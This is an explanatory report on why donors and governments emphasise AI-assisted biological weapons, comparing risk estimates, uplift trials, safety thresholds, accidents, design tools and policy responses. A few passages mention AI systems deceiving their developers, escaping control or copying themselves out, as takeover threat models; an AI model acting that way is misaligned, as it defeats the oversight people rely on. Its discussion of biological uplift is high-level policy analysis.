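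Two other estimates express the danger in deaths. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, considers models that can give amateurs significant help with biological weapons. It estimates that releasing them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than keeping them behind strong safeguards. Most years would bring no deaths, and the average comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. It models a rise in the annual risk from 0.15% to 1.0%, and about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year.

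The Centre estimates fewer deaths than the LessWrong writer but a larger increase in the chance of an epidemic. Its figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). The LessWrong writer puts the rise in annual risk at "somewhat more than 0.1%" and reaches a higher total by assuming a far deadlier pandemic. On that assumption, a rise of 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would take about 0.33 points. The two therefore disagree mainly about how deadly an amateur's epidemic would be, which a test of whether AI helps novices doesn't measure.

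The LessWrong writer accepts the high death toll but still ranks AI takeover far above it. The writer estimates roughly a 30% chance of takeover and an expected loss of perhaps 20% of humanity from takeover and other causes. That loss is about 1.6 billion people, as many as would die in 16,000 years at 100,000 deaths a year. The writer argues that people worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against releasing such models, because outside researchers can use them for safety work and because they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The writer also thinks better DNA synthesis screening could remove most of the biological danger at this level of ability.

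One reader of the essay thought the 0.1% probability was too low. Another thought it was too high, pointing out that terrorists have long had cheap ways to kill many people but have rarely used them, so few may be trying to kill as many people as possible. The writer agreed that this lowers the risk substantially, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify such a small probability.

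### Is there good evidence for extinction by pathogen?

Critics of the 1–3% estimate mostly accept that engineered pandemics could be terrible, but they doubt that one could end humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad, replying to Cotra, said there was little evidence for existential risk from biology. He said he had found it very hard to get anyone to tell him what they were worried about, and when they did, he didn't find their concerns very plausible.

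Snyder-Beattie answered with mirror bacteria, which he considers an existential risk if the world is unprepared. They are a better example than most because scientists have publicly explained the danger, which extends to animals and plants. But he had told Wiblin that his estimate of the extinction risk from them had fallen from 1–2% to perhaps 0.25%, because most of the scientists who had wanted to make them now opposed it. By that estimate, his best public example accounts for between a twelfth and a quarter of the 1–3%. The rest has to come from threats he describes only in general terms, and he says there are examples he won't publish.

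The blog series *Exaggerating the risks* makes the sceptical case at length. One part argues that the estimates Snyder-Beattie and Piers Millett published in 2017 have little credible support, even though they are already orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists. Another argues that Toby Ord gave too little evidence for his much higher figure.

The highest annual figure in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's older calculations, 1.4 in a million for terrorism, comes to about 0.01% over 75 years. That matches the superforecasters' median but is about 200 times lower than the newer figure of 2%. Snyder-Beattie attributes more than 99% of the extinction risk to technology, so he has reason not to treat figures based on past attacks as a forecast, but that isn't evidence for a new figure.

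If the superforecasters are right about biology, halving the extinction risk it poses would lower that risk by 0.005 percentage points. A relative cut of 0.02% in a 25% AI risk would do as much good, so a longtermist donor would have little reason to fund the Four Pillars plan as a way to prevent extinction. A donor who cares about people alive today would have more reason, because the case for preventing epidemics that kill hundreds of thousands or millions doesn't depend on extinction estimates.

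### How does biology compare with other misuses of AI?

Cotra's 20–30% estimate covers AI risk as a whole, and she didn't divide it among takeover, coups, cyberattacks and other dangers. Snyder-Beattie gave Wiblin a number for biology only. Their estimates show that they put AI risk as a whole above biology, but not where they rank biology among misuses of AI.

Donors and others have suggested that biological misuse would be more severe than other kinds. Snyder-Beattie argues that biological weapons are more frightening than chemical ones because they copy themselves and spread, whereas somebody has to deliver a poison to each victim. Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony singled out biology among large-scale misuses, which suggests that he ranked it first among them, though not above the danger from autonomous systems.

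Other donors have said less about how they rank risks. Coefficient Giving's 2026 biosecurity call covered only biological dangers, so it doesn't show how the funder ranks them against other risks. The OpenAI Foundation hasn't said how it divides its resilience money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has no biosecurity round, which is weak evidence that biology isn't its top concern.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an outside critique addressed to Open Philanthropy, argues that the organisation gave AI-assisted pandemics too little weight. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe related to highly capable AI at about 12%, half of it from causes other than loss of control. It takes misaligned, power-seeking AI to be Open Philanthropy's core threat model, and urges the organisation to pay more attention to engineered pandemics and nuclear war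 made worse by AI.

A broader group of specialists doesn't clearly single out biology either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The five harms they rated most severe for the next five years were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. The weapons category covers hacking as well as biological, chemical, nuclear and other weapons, so biology could account for most or little of its ranking.

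The experts also estimated a more than 10% chance that centralised power would have catastrophic results, even if governments and companies took practical steps against it. Using AI to seize control of a country is also misuse, and the harm could last for generations. A donor who agreed with Snyder-Beattie about pandemics, but thought an AI-assisted coup was more likely or would do more lasting harm, would rank biology second among misuse risks.

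## Do donors favour this risk because officials understand it?

An official can quickly grasp the danger of a terrorist with a biological weapon. It takes much longer to explain why an AI system might deceive its developers and escape their control, and the official may still not believe it. A donor who mainly fears AI takeover might therefore fund work on biological misuse, because that risk gives officials a reason to test and regulate AI even if they doubt that a takeover could happen.

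### Why the risk is easy to grasp

AI-enabled biological weapons are easy to understand as an extension of a familiar worry about terrorists. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, gave his annual speech on threats to the country on 13 October 2026. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he said that many terrorists have wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons since al-Qaeda's attacks of 2001, but have found them hard to get.

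Governments also have a treaty and agencies for biological threats, and laboratories follow established safety standards. Pathogens attack the human body, which doctors understand well. Rules for reporting AI accidents are newer and patchier, and a hostile AI system might attack through computers, infrastructure or politics, so it isn't obvious which ministry should take charge.

Holden Karnofsky, a former leader of Open Philanthropy, built a policy proposal around a weapons example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Its publisher, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is a think tank separate from the Carnegie Corporation, which once funded biosecurity. An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will delay it unless certain protections are in place.

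Karnofsky calls the dangerous ability a "tripwire". In his example, a model crosses it if its advice would give a malicious person without deep expertise a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and must store its weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Karnofsky leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers COVID-19, with its estimated 7–13 million excess deaths, as a reference point. Officials can compare a death toll with that of a pandemic they remember.

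The example also comes with a test. Ideally, researchers would ask people without relevant expertise to make a weapon, some with AI and some without, and see who succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, but Karnofsky lists substitutes:

- Participants can do laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties but involve nothing dangerous.
- A human expert can play the part of a future AI model over text chat, so that researchers learn which steps beginners most need help with.
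- Testers can ask a model questions about biology or chemistry. If it does worse than people working without AI, it is unlikely to be a good substitute for an expert adviser.

An official can accept such a commitment without judging how likely the danger is. Karnofsky presents this as an advantage, since people disagree sharply about whether major AI risks are imminent. Those who expect the ability soon would get protections soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive would be agreeing to pay for little more than testing.

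He also argues that many threat models call for the same protections, which is a reason a donor with other worries might like the example. Securing model weights, he says, would probably help against dangers that nobody has noticed yet. A government that required secure storage because of terrorists would presumably also make it harder for an AI system to copy itself out of its developer's control.

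### What the rival explanations predict

The four explanations for the emphasis on biology each predict a somewhat different pattern of grants.

| Reason for favouring biology | Which misuse risks get money | What the grants buy | What would change the giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials understand it | Biology, and about equally any other risk officials understand as well, such as cyberattacks | Briefings, demonstrations, tests with a clear pass mark, groups that know officials | Officials lose interest, or come to accept AI takeover as a danger |
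| It is the largest misuse risk | The ones donors estimate to be worst | Defences against the worst cases, however strange they seem to officials | New estimates of the risk |
| The work is tractable | The ones with promising projects | Whatever cuts the risk most per dollar, with or without officials' help | Projects succeed, fail or run out |
| Staff and grantees were already there | The ones with an existing team | New work on AI by old grantees | Staff leave, or the donor hires a team for another risk |

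When a project needs a government's consent, officials' understanding of the risk also makes the project easier to carry out, so it is hard to tell which of the two attracts donors. The most useful evidence therefore comes from grants that need no official's agreement, and from a donor's neglect of another misuse that officials understand just as well. Both count against the idea that donors favour this risk because officials understand it.

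### Grants for reaching officials

Some of the money goes to persuasion. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford University $198,000 for an educational workshop on biosecurity that congressional staff attended. The grant came from Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, and its description doesn't mention AI. It equals about 0.6% of the $32.1 million in Open Philanthropy's listed biosecurity grants from roughly 2023 to 2025.

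The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense gets much more. Longterm Wiki's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense* (2026) records two grants from January 2025, worth $4.6 million over two years, for its work on American biodefence policy. They followed an earlier grant in July 2022. The commission, now part of the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, held a public meeting on AI and biological threats in June 2026. It then made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its biodefence plan, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026).

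A donor who wanted to reach officials through biology could hardly have picked a better grantee. But Open Philanthropy had been funding the commission since 2015, before it had any interest in AI-enabled weapons, so the grants fit the inherited-grantee explanation just as well. The commission's requests don't fit a plan to get AI regulated either. It asks the government to invest in five areas:

- AI-enabled disease surveillance and diagnostics
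- development of vaccines and treatments
- forensic work to trace the source of an outbreak
- evaluations and safeguards for AI models
- DNA synthesis screening that adapts to new threats

Only the fourth deals directly with the models that AI companies release.

The clearest sign that donors want to persuade officials is a proposal for a permanent team that would show them what AI can do. It is one of ten projects that a member of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team listed for people looking for work in the field. The staff member argues that most senior policymakers haven't seen how much a leading model could help someone design a pathogen, and that watching a model coach a non-expert makes a stronger impression than skimming a paper. By mid-2027 the team would have briefed senior staff in every relevant congressional office and federal agency, and officials in at least five other countries.

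When biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande briefed government officials on AI and pandemics, he brought a prop to illustrate what a chatbot had helped him plan, and it reportedly made a powerful impression on them.

The staff member wants the demonstrations to neither overstate nor understate what models can do, which will be difficult. Like the 2023 classroom exercise, a demonstration has no comparison group. The suggested example, in which a model guides a beginner through designing a piece of DNA, also resembles a task from the largest laboratory trial so far, where only 12 of the 77 people with AI assembled the DNA. An official who watched one smooth session would probably guess a much higher success rate. A fair briefing would have to include the trial's results, which would make it less dramatic.

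Of the other nine projects, five concern masks, clean rooms, air monitoring and food reserves. One would regularly test the safeguards of DNA sellers and AI companies, one deals with mirror bacteria, one would raise public awareness of engineered pandemics, and one would recruit leaders for the other projects. The awareness project is based on the view that there is almost no serious public discussion of catastrophic biological threats. People who thought their subject was already easy to win support for would be unlikely to say that.

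### Do donors say they lead with biology because it persuades?

No donor seems to have said publicly that it funds work on AI and biology because the subject helps win officials' support. Before AI was part of the discussion, Open Philanthropy did say that the government's interest was part of biosecurity's appeal, when it first ranked catastrophic risks and again when it renewed its support for the biodefence commission. It did not describe biology on either occasion as a way to get officials interested in AI.

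Karnofsky's paper comes closest to a donor using biology in this way, but he no longer worked for a donor when he wrote it. He announced his departure from Open Philanthropy on 29 April 2024, about five months before the paper appeared (Karnofsky 2024, *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*). However, he had already helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and he described his work at Carnegie as a continuation of the previous year's.

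The paper also doesn't say that he picked the weapons example to persuade anyone. He calls it illustrative and wanted a relatively clear case, free of the commercial and legal concerns that affect companies' own policies. He mentions other possible tripwires, including help with cyberattacks, persuasion and AI systems that carry out dangerous tasks on their own. He also says that if-then commitments are better suited to risks that arrive as a few distinct catastrophes than to harms that build up through many small incidents, which makes a biological attack a natural example, whatever officials think of it. He used the weapons example again that December in a follow-up for the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

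Grantees are more open about their methods. NTI says policymakers must both understand biological risks and want to act on them, so it tries to make the dangers "understandable and tangible" without scare tactics. But NTI worked on biological weapons long before chatbots, so it is explaining a risk that it already existed to reduce.

The accusation that people talk about biological weapons in place of what they really fear comes from inside the AI safety movement. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a supplement to the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares reports that the two have spent years watching friends in policy "shop around" problems such as chatbot-assisted bioterrorism. He considers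 the tactic dishonest and thinks officials can often tell.

Soares's account is the most direct testimony that people choose the subject because it persuades, and he knows many of those involved. But he names nobody, and he is describing policy advocates, whose donors may have had other reasons for funding them. When someone told him that many people in Washington really do care about AI-enabled biological risk, he guessed at their motives, replying that they were probably choosing, perhaps without realising it, the issues they thought would succeed.

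Soares also doubts that officials are easier to persuade about biological weapons than about AI takeover. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, which he thought could start within three years.

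One dinner is weak evidence, and Soares was promoting a book when he published the story. He also reports that members of Congress who praised the book privately would not endorse it publicly. If politicians will warn of bioterrorism in a speech but mention extinction only in private, biological weapons are still the easier risk to act on.

### Grants that legibility explains badly

If donors chose biology for its effect on officials, much of their money should go to work that officials see or take part in. The older biosecurity grants partly fit this pattern. About 42% of the listed money was in grants mostly to policy groups, fellowships and academic centres, and only 18% was for detection, air cleaning and protective equipment.

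The Four Pillars plan fits this explanation much less well, because it allows for officials who are never persuaded of the risk. A respirator protects its wearer regardless of what officials believe, and philanthropists could buy the respirators themselves. A grantee called ProEquip is already working towards a stockpile for American essential workers.

Such work is also a hard sell, according to one advocate in the effective altruism movement, who wrote that as memories of COVID-19 fade, many countries are cutting money for pandemic preparedness and winding down programmes that monitor wastewater for disease. Masks and lockdowns have become politically toxic in places. The advocate advised attaching neglected projects to problems that ministries already track, such as drug-resistant infections, and paying people to make those connections, which donors often don't fund. This is one person's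 impression, but a donor who had picked biology because officials were eager to hear about it would expect the opposite.

People who mainly fear AI may use biology to make AI's dangers concrete, but the complaint also suggests that people who mainly fear pandemics may use AI to make an old subject urgent again, as supporters of DNA synthesis screening have done. For a biosecurity team that predates chatbots, the second motive is at least as plausible as the first.

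Cyberattacks are a better test of this explanation, because officials understand them at least as well as biological attacks. Intelligence agencies already defend computer networks, companies report breaches, and hacking ability is easier to test than laboratory skill. Biden's 2023 order on AI covered both risks, and a declaration signed by 29 countries that year expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. If donors chose risks because officials understood them, Coefficient Giving should have a team for cyber misuse as large as its biology team, but its list of focus areas doesn't include cyber misuse. Its history of biosecurity grantmaking explains that difference better.

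Donors probably see less need to fund cybersecurity because governments and companies already spend heavily on it. Adding this to the legibility explanation would make it depend on neglectedness rather than on what officials understand.

Donors to AI policy work in general don't seem intent on persuasion either. A former advocate who counted the people working on American AI governance estimated that there were three researchers for every advocate, and complained that donors kept paying for new ideas while nobody pushed the old ones through Congress. His count didn't cover biosecurity, and he had an interest in more money for advocacy. Still, if donors had settled on biology as their best argument, they would presumably want more advocates making that argument.

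### What governments did with the message

Both American parties have paid attention to biological threats from AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, like Biden's earlier order, proposed defences against them. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought specialists together with officials from a national commission on biotechnology and staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan, both Democrats, to discuss AI and biology. Participants broadly agreed that progress in the two fields was changing biological risk.

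Officials have been slow to turn their interest into law. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, uses DNA synthesis screening as its main example of how slowly even cheap, obvious measures advance. The AI Action Plan mentioned screening, but the government still hadn't made it compulsory. Even the November 2026 rules apply only to people who take federal money.

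The bigger problem for the legibility explanation is that Trump kept Biden's DNA screening framework but revoked the order that made AI companies report their safety tests. An official can accept that AI makes biological weapons more dangerous and respond by regulating DNA instead of AI. *AI Biorisk*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, recommends roughly this. It argues that AI is the wrong point in the chain to regulate, and that people who want AI rules rarely explain how AI alone would let an untrained person make a new weapon. A donor whose real aim was to regulate AI could not rely on concern about biological weapons to achieve it.

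Britain made a larger commitment in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an independent nonprofit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from AI companies. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The companies are mostly giving their own products, which presumably cost them less than the stated value. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will also take part.

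The lab will first develop ways to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments. Its mission includes risks that AI makes worse, but it won't initially check AI companies' models. Britain's AI Security Institute already does that, and it received another £120 million in the same announcement.

The government's wider package is a useful comparison of what officials find legible, because ministers divided public money among several AI risks at once. According to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, it included:

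| Purpose | Public money |
|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million |
| Disease surveillance and treatments for priority pathogens | £65 million |
| National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to strengthen defences | £60 million |
| A centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical computer systems | £70 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |

British officials funded biology and cybersecurity on a similar scale, giving them £165 million and £130 million respectively. They also had reasons for some of this spending that were unrelated to any donor's argument. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (the headline gives the wrong currency), describes the new institutions as part of Britain's attempt to stay relevant in AI as an "honest broker" although American and Chinese companies build the leading models. Britain had also been spending on biology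 without reference to AI. The UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* describes a billion-pound investment, announced in 2025, to prepare for natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks.

Donors may have helped bring about the lab by supporting the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, but there is no public evidence that the centre proposed it. The government hopes philanthropists will also fund the lab, so some donors may now follow officials into the subject instead of leading them.

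McCallum's speech suggests that officials are beginning to understand takeover too. Among the ways people might misuse AI, he gave the "greatest weight" to biological weapons, though he said the threat had not yet materialised. He also said the possibility that AI systems could out-think humans deserved the serious attention it was getting, including inside MI5. If donors had used biology mainly as a stand-in for takeover, they would need it less once security chiefs discussed takeover in public. Yet Coefficient Giving's biosecurity spending more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, as officials began to do so.

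### Choosing a risk and describing it

Officials' interest in biological misuse is weak evidence about why donors fund work on it, because officials would probably be interested whatever the donors' reasons. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that donors chose biology because officials understand the risk and that they chose it because the risk is large. This person estimates a 90% chance that officials would be interested in the first case and an 80% chance in the second. Learning that officials are interested should then raise the probability of the first explanation only from 50% to 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7). The numbers are invented, but any two similar probabilities would also produce a small change.

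Donors could also have influenced officials. They funded think tanks and congressional fellows who explained AI and biology to the government, so some of the officials' interest may be a result of those earlier grants.

Donors and officials may also have arrived at the same risk separately, for the same reasons. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI system's release while it remains unsolved. He observes that problems obscure to officials are also likely to be obscure to researchers and funders. If so, grantmakers may find biological weapons vivid and concrete just as officials do, without any plan to persuade anyone. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (Dai, 2025) lists examples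 of obscure problems, such as how an economy run by highly coordinated AI systems might concentrate power.

Dai mainly argues that donors worried about extinction should be wary of legible problems, because solving one removes an obstacle to releasing more powerful AI and so leaves less time for the problems nobody has noticed. He doesn't mention biology, and his argument applies to only part of the work on biological risk. Better filters against dangerous biological questions may let a company release a model sooner, because companies such as Anthropic require strong safeguards for models that might help with weapons. But no company is waiting for respirators or compulsory DNA screening before it releases a model.

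Some readers of the essay doubted that leaders would hold back an AI system even for a problem they understood. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release their models regardless, better safeguards simply make the releases safer. Dai also acknowledges an older reply by the researcher Paul Christiano that work on an easily understood problem can build the skills needed for a more obscure one. Dario Amodei similarly told the Senate that handling nearer dangers would serve as practice.

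Donors usually favour neglected problems, which also gives them a reason to avoid those that officials already understand. A donor who applied this test strictly would leave outbreak detection to Britain's new lab and look for work that no ministry will fund. Coefficient Giving's interest in home-made clean rooms and mirror bacteria looks more like a search for such work than for popular causes.

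A donor can also choose a risk because it is large, then describe it in the terms officials find easiest to understand. The Coefficient Giving staff member's proposal for demonstrations fits this explanation, because the staff member already works on biology and wants officials to take the risk seriously. Officials' understanding explains the donor's choice only if the donor would have funded less work on biology if officials had not understood the risk.

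In a discussion of his essay on courage, Soares proposed a version of this test, asking whether the people who now talk about AI-enabled biology would still put it first if everyone already agreed that the race to build superhuman AI was suicidal. Snyder-Beattie seems to pass, since he chose biology when most of his Oxford colleagues worked on AI and didn't need it to hide a fear of AI that he was embarrassed to admit.

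The test is harder to apply to donors who fund policy advocates in Washington, because outsiders can't see how these donors compare applications. The former advocate who counted researchers and lobbyists also examined five large AI safety funders and found that they apply no formal scoring criteria to most AI governance grants. He sent them his findings before publishing, and he says none of their corrections changed that conclusion. Mainstream foundations often publish how many points they award for each quality they want in a project. If AI safety funders did the same, outsiders could see how much credit, if any, a proposal gets for being easy to explain to officials.

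## What does the emphasis on biological misuse leave out?

Most AI-bio evaluations test whether a chatbot could help a beginner carry out a deliberate attack. Some biosecurity specialists think this focus neglects skilled attackers, laboratory accidents, biological design tools and ordinary disease control. Other critics point out that AI already causes damage in computer networks, while harm from biological misuse is still mostly predicted.

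### Skilled attackers

Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience thinks evaluators have concentrated on the wrong attackers. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded in January 2026, he described a 2024 paper in which he and his colleagues sorted attackers into five kinds, from novices to highly capable groups. They expected AI to help the middle groups most, because novices would mostly fail even with good advice and the strongest groups could manage without it. The Soviet Union, for example, could already make pandemic viruses in the 1980s. Open Philanthropy funds Moulange's think tank, so this criticism comes from within the donors' own network.

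Wiblin suggested picturing an S-shaped curve, with expertise along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. Advice moves a person along the curve, which changes their chance of success only a little at the flat ends but a lot on the steep part. The table uses invented figures for a moderately hard task, with AI moving each attacker the same distance along the curve.

| Attacker | Chance of success alone | Chance with AI | Multiplied by | Percentage points gained |
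|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.67% | 1.80% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Trained person | 38% | 62% | 1.6 | 24 |
| Specialist team | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.01 | 1.1 |

AI advice multiplies novices' chance of success the most, but it raises trained people's chance by far more percentage points, and the percentage-point gain determines how many extra attacks succeed. Studies that report only a multiple can therefore make novices look like the main problem. The skill level at which advice helps most also depends on the task. For a simple chemical attack, novices might gain the most, while for mirror bacteria only a state programme or a top academic laboratory would be close enough to success for advice to matter.

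Moulange's best evidence was a series of Anthropic's tests on people with doctorates. Those who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than those without AI, users of Claude Opus 4 did noticeably better, and users of Claude Opus 4.5 came close to a warning level Anthropic had set in advance. The groups were small, but Anthropic's later trial with 33 biologists supported the same conclusion.

He also said that researchers had looked for uplift among novices and hadn't really found it, which was only half right. Within weeks, Zhang and colleagues reported a large gain for novices on computer-based tasks, while the largest laboratory trial found no significant gain. So few people finished that trial that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result, as its organisers acknowledge in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The *International AI Safety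 Report 2026*, to which Moulange contributed, calls the evidence on real-world uplift mixed.

### Why evaluators chose novices

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares six companies' safety policies and finds that they use slight variations on one threshold, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat. The companies fully agreed only on the importance of measuring how much models help low-skilled people. According to Moulange, the stated reason for focusing on novices was that they had the furthest to go and so would gain first. He suspected that convenience also mattered, because undergraduates are plentiful and work for little money.

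Beginners are also easier to study than experts. People who have never worked in a laboratory are much alike, so a random split produces two similar groups. Two virologists may differ by 20 years of experience, so researchers could instead give each expert two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare that expert's results.

At least one AI company, Reflection, chose what to test partly for its persuasive value. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that it picked the pathogen and the novice attacker it studied "to provide the most convincing evidence to the broadest set of stakeholders". So the wish to persuade can affect what evaluators measure, even when it doesn't explain why donors care about biology. Reflection concluded that neither of the two models it compared offers novices material uplift, but its trial was too small to show that and had no comparison group using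 only the internet.

A better argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. If one person in a million wants to kill on a vast scale, a country of 300 million people would have 300 of them, but its 200,000 people with biology doctorates would include only 0.2 on average. If all of them tried, the gains in the table imply that AI would add about 3.4 successful attacks by novices and 0.05 by people with doctorates. Novices would account for fewer of the added attacks only if AI raised their chance of success by less than about one in 6,000, which is too small a gain for any affordable trial to detect.

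This calculation assumes that murderous intent is equally rare in both groups, but the few known cases suggest otherwise. People with graduate degrees led Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, and the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was one of the US government's leading anthrax experts, though nobody has proved his guilt. People with a biology degree but no doctorate also complicate the calculation, because they are numerous and partly trained.

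The companies' policies are broader than their trials. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's 2024 policy assumed an attacker with a basic scientific education, funding and up to a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also set higher thresholds for help to experts or state programmes, and Meta's policy considers moderately skilled groups. Even so, if a company waits to act until beginners succeed in a laboratory, its models may already have been helping specialists for some time.

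Some skilled people already seem to be trying to use AI to make biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked several users who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. Some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories abroad, according to Enikos's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting. Such requests don't prove that a weapons programme exists. Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy told the newspaper that chatbots had so far had a relatively limited effect on biological risk.

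### Accidents

The Centre for the Governance of AI argues in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* that the debate has focused on deliberate misuse and given too little attention to accidents. Laboratory leaks are not uncommon, according to a history in the BMJ, a medical journal, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Accidents also happen in secret weapons programmes, so a careless would-be attacker is a danger even without a deliberate release.

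AI could increase the number of accidents by increasing the amount of biology people do. If it doubled the number of risky experiments and cut the accident rate by a quarter, there would still be 50% more accidents (2 × 0.75 = 1.5). GovAI is particularly worried about what it calls grey-zone actors, such as hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories, who mean no harm but work with dangerous materials at the margins of the usual safety rules.

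In the Active Site trial, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave beginners bad advice. Such advice protects the public when it makes a terrorist's project fail, but it could cause an accident if an honest amateur followed it while handling something hazardous. Current trials provide little evidence about this danger because they use harmless materials and count completed tasks.

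GovAI has four immediate proposals:

- People who want access to the riskiest AI models and other controlled tools should have to show that they meet biosafety standards.
- A central registry should collect accidents and near misses involving AI and biology.
- Insurers, grantmakers and investors should check biosafety standards before they commit money.
- Automated laboratories should have containment standards, and rules for when to stop an experiment so that people can review it.

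Donors could adopt the third proposal without waiting for a government to act. Several of these measures would also hinder attackers, since safety inspections and near-miss reports can expose work that someone is trying to hide.

Donors who fear extinction can reasonably reply that most accidents are small. GovAI agrees that accidents are usually less severe than misuse, and it presents biosafety as a foundation for measures against catastrophic attacks, not a replacement for them. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Coefficient Giving attributes only about 5% of the worst human-caused biological risk to well-meaning scientists, though his team has still addressed that risk through its work against mirror bacteria. The gap is mainly in ordinary laboratory safety and tests of AI models.

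### Biological design tools

The design tools have advanced quickly. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect only bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times. Moulange said the most unusual one differed by about 7% from any known virus. The same interview covered a Microsoft study in which researchers used freely available tools to redesign a known toxin on a computer, and DNA screening software missed some versions.

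About 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse, according to Fattahi's (2026) summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found no link between a tool's potential for misuse and whether its code is open, Transformer reported. Both organisations have received money from Open Philanthropy, so donors have helped to survey this field, but surveys can't establish what a particular tool enables its users to do.

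Design tools are harder to test than chatbots. An expert can grade a chatbot's answer, but the only sure way to check a designed organism is to make it, which would be dangerous and often illegal if it might infect people. The Microsoft team never made the toxins it designed and used other software to predict whether they would work. Researchers can test with harmless viruses instead, but nobody knows how far success in designing a virus that infects bacteria carries over to one that infects people.

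Safeguards are harder too, because many of the tools are free to download. Moulange thinks the most promising protection for openly released models is to train them without dangerous data. He estimates that undoing this protection now costs hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing. If effective computing power, which includes gains in efficiency, keeps growing tenfold a year, the cost will fall to a few thousand dollars in two years. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Moulange wants a technical group to spend 12 months trying to build the best possible safeguards, and funders to put their money elsewhere if it fails.

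NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) warns that limiting access to the tools may prevent some misuse but also leaves outsiders knowing less about what the models can do. As a compromise, some companies let customers use a tool through a website without releasing the underlying model.

Donors are partly justified in starting with chatbots, because few people can use design tools well. That justification will weaken if AI agents learn to run the tools for users who don't understand them. Evaluators would then need to test agents and design tools together, as SecureBio has begun to do with agents that write code and design DNA. For tools already on the internet, physical defences and checks on DNA orders are likely to achieve more than any safeguard that developers add now.

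### Public health

David Manheim thinks most of what should be done about biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly told Transformer that the basic gaps in biosecurity and biodefence are "where we'd get the most bang for our buck".

Their criticism applies to much of the public debate but only weakly to the donors. Even on the most generous definition, only about half of the biosecurity grants in the available records could count as AI work. Coefficient Giving now plans mainly to buy masks, clean indoor air and detect new pathogens. Moulange also supports these defences and considers them more robust than safeguards built into AI models. He is enthusiastic, too, about vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses. Several of these vaccines are in mid- to late-stage trials.

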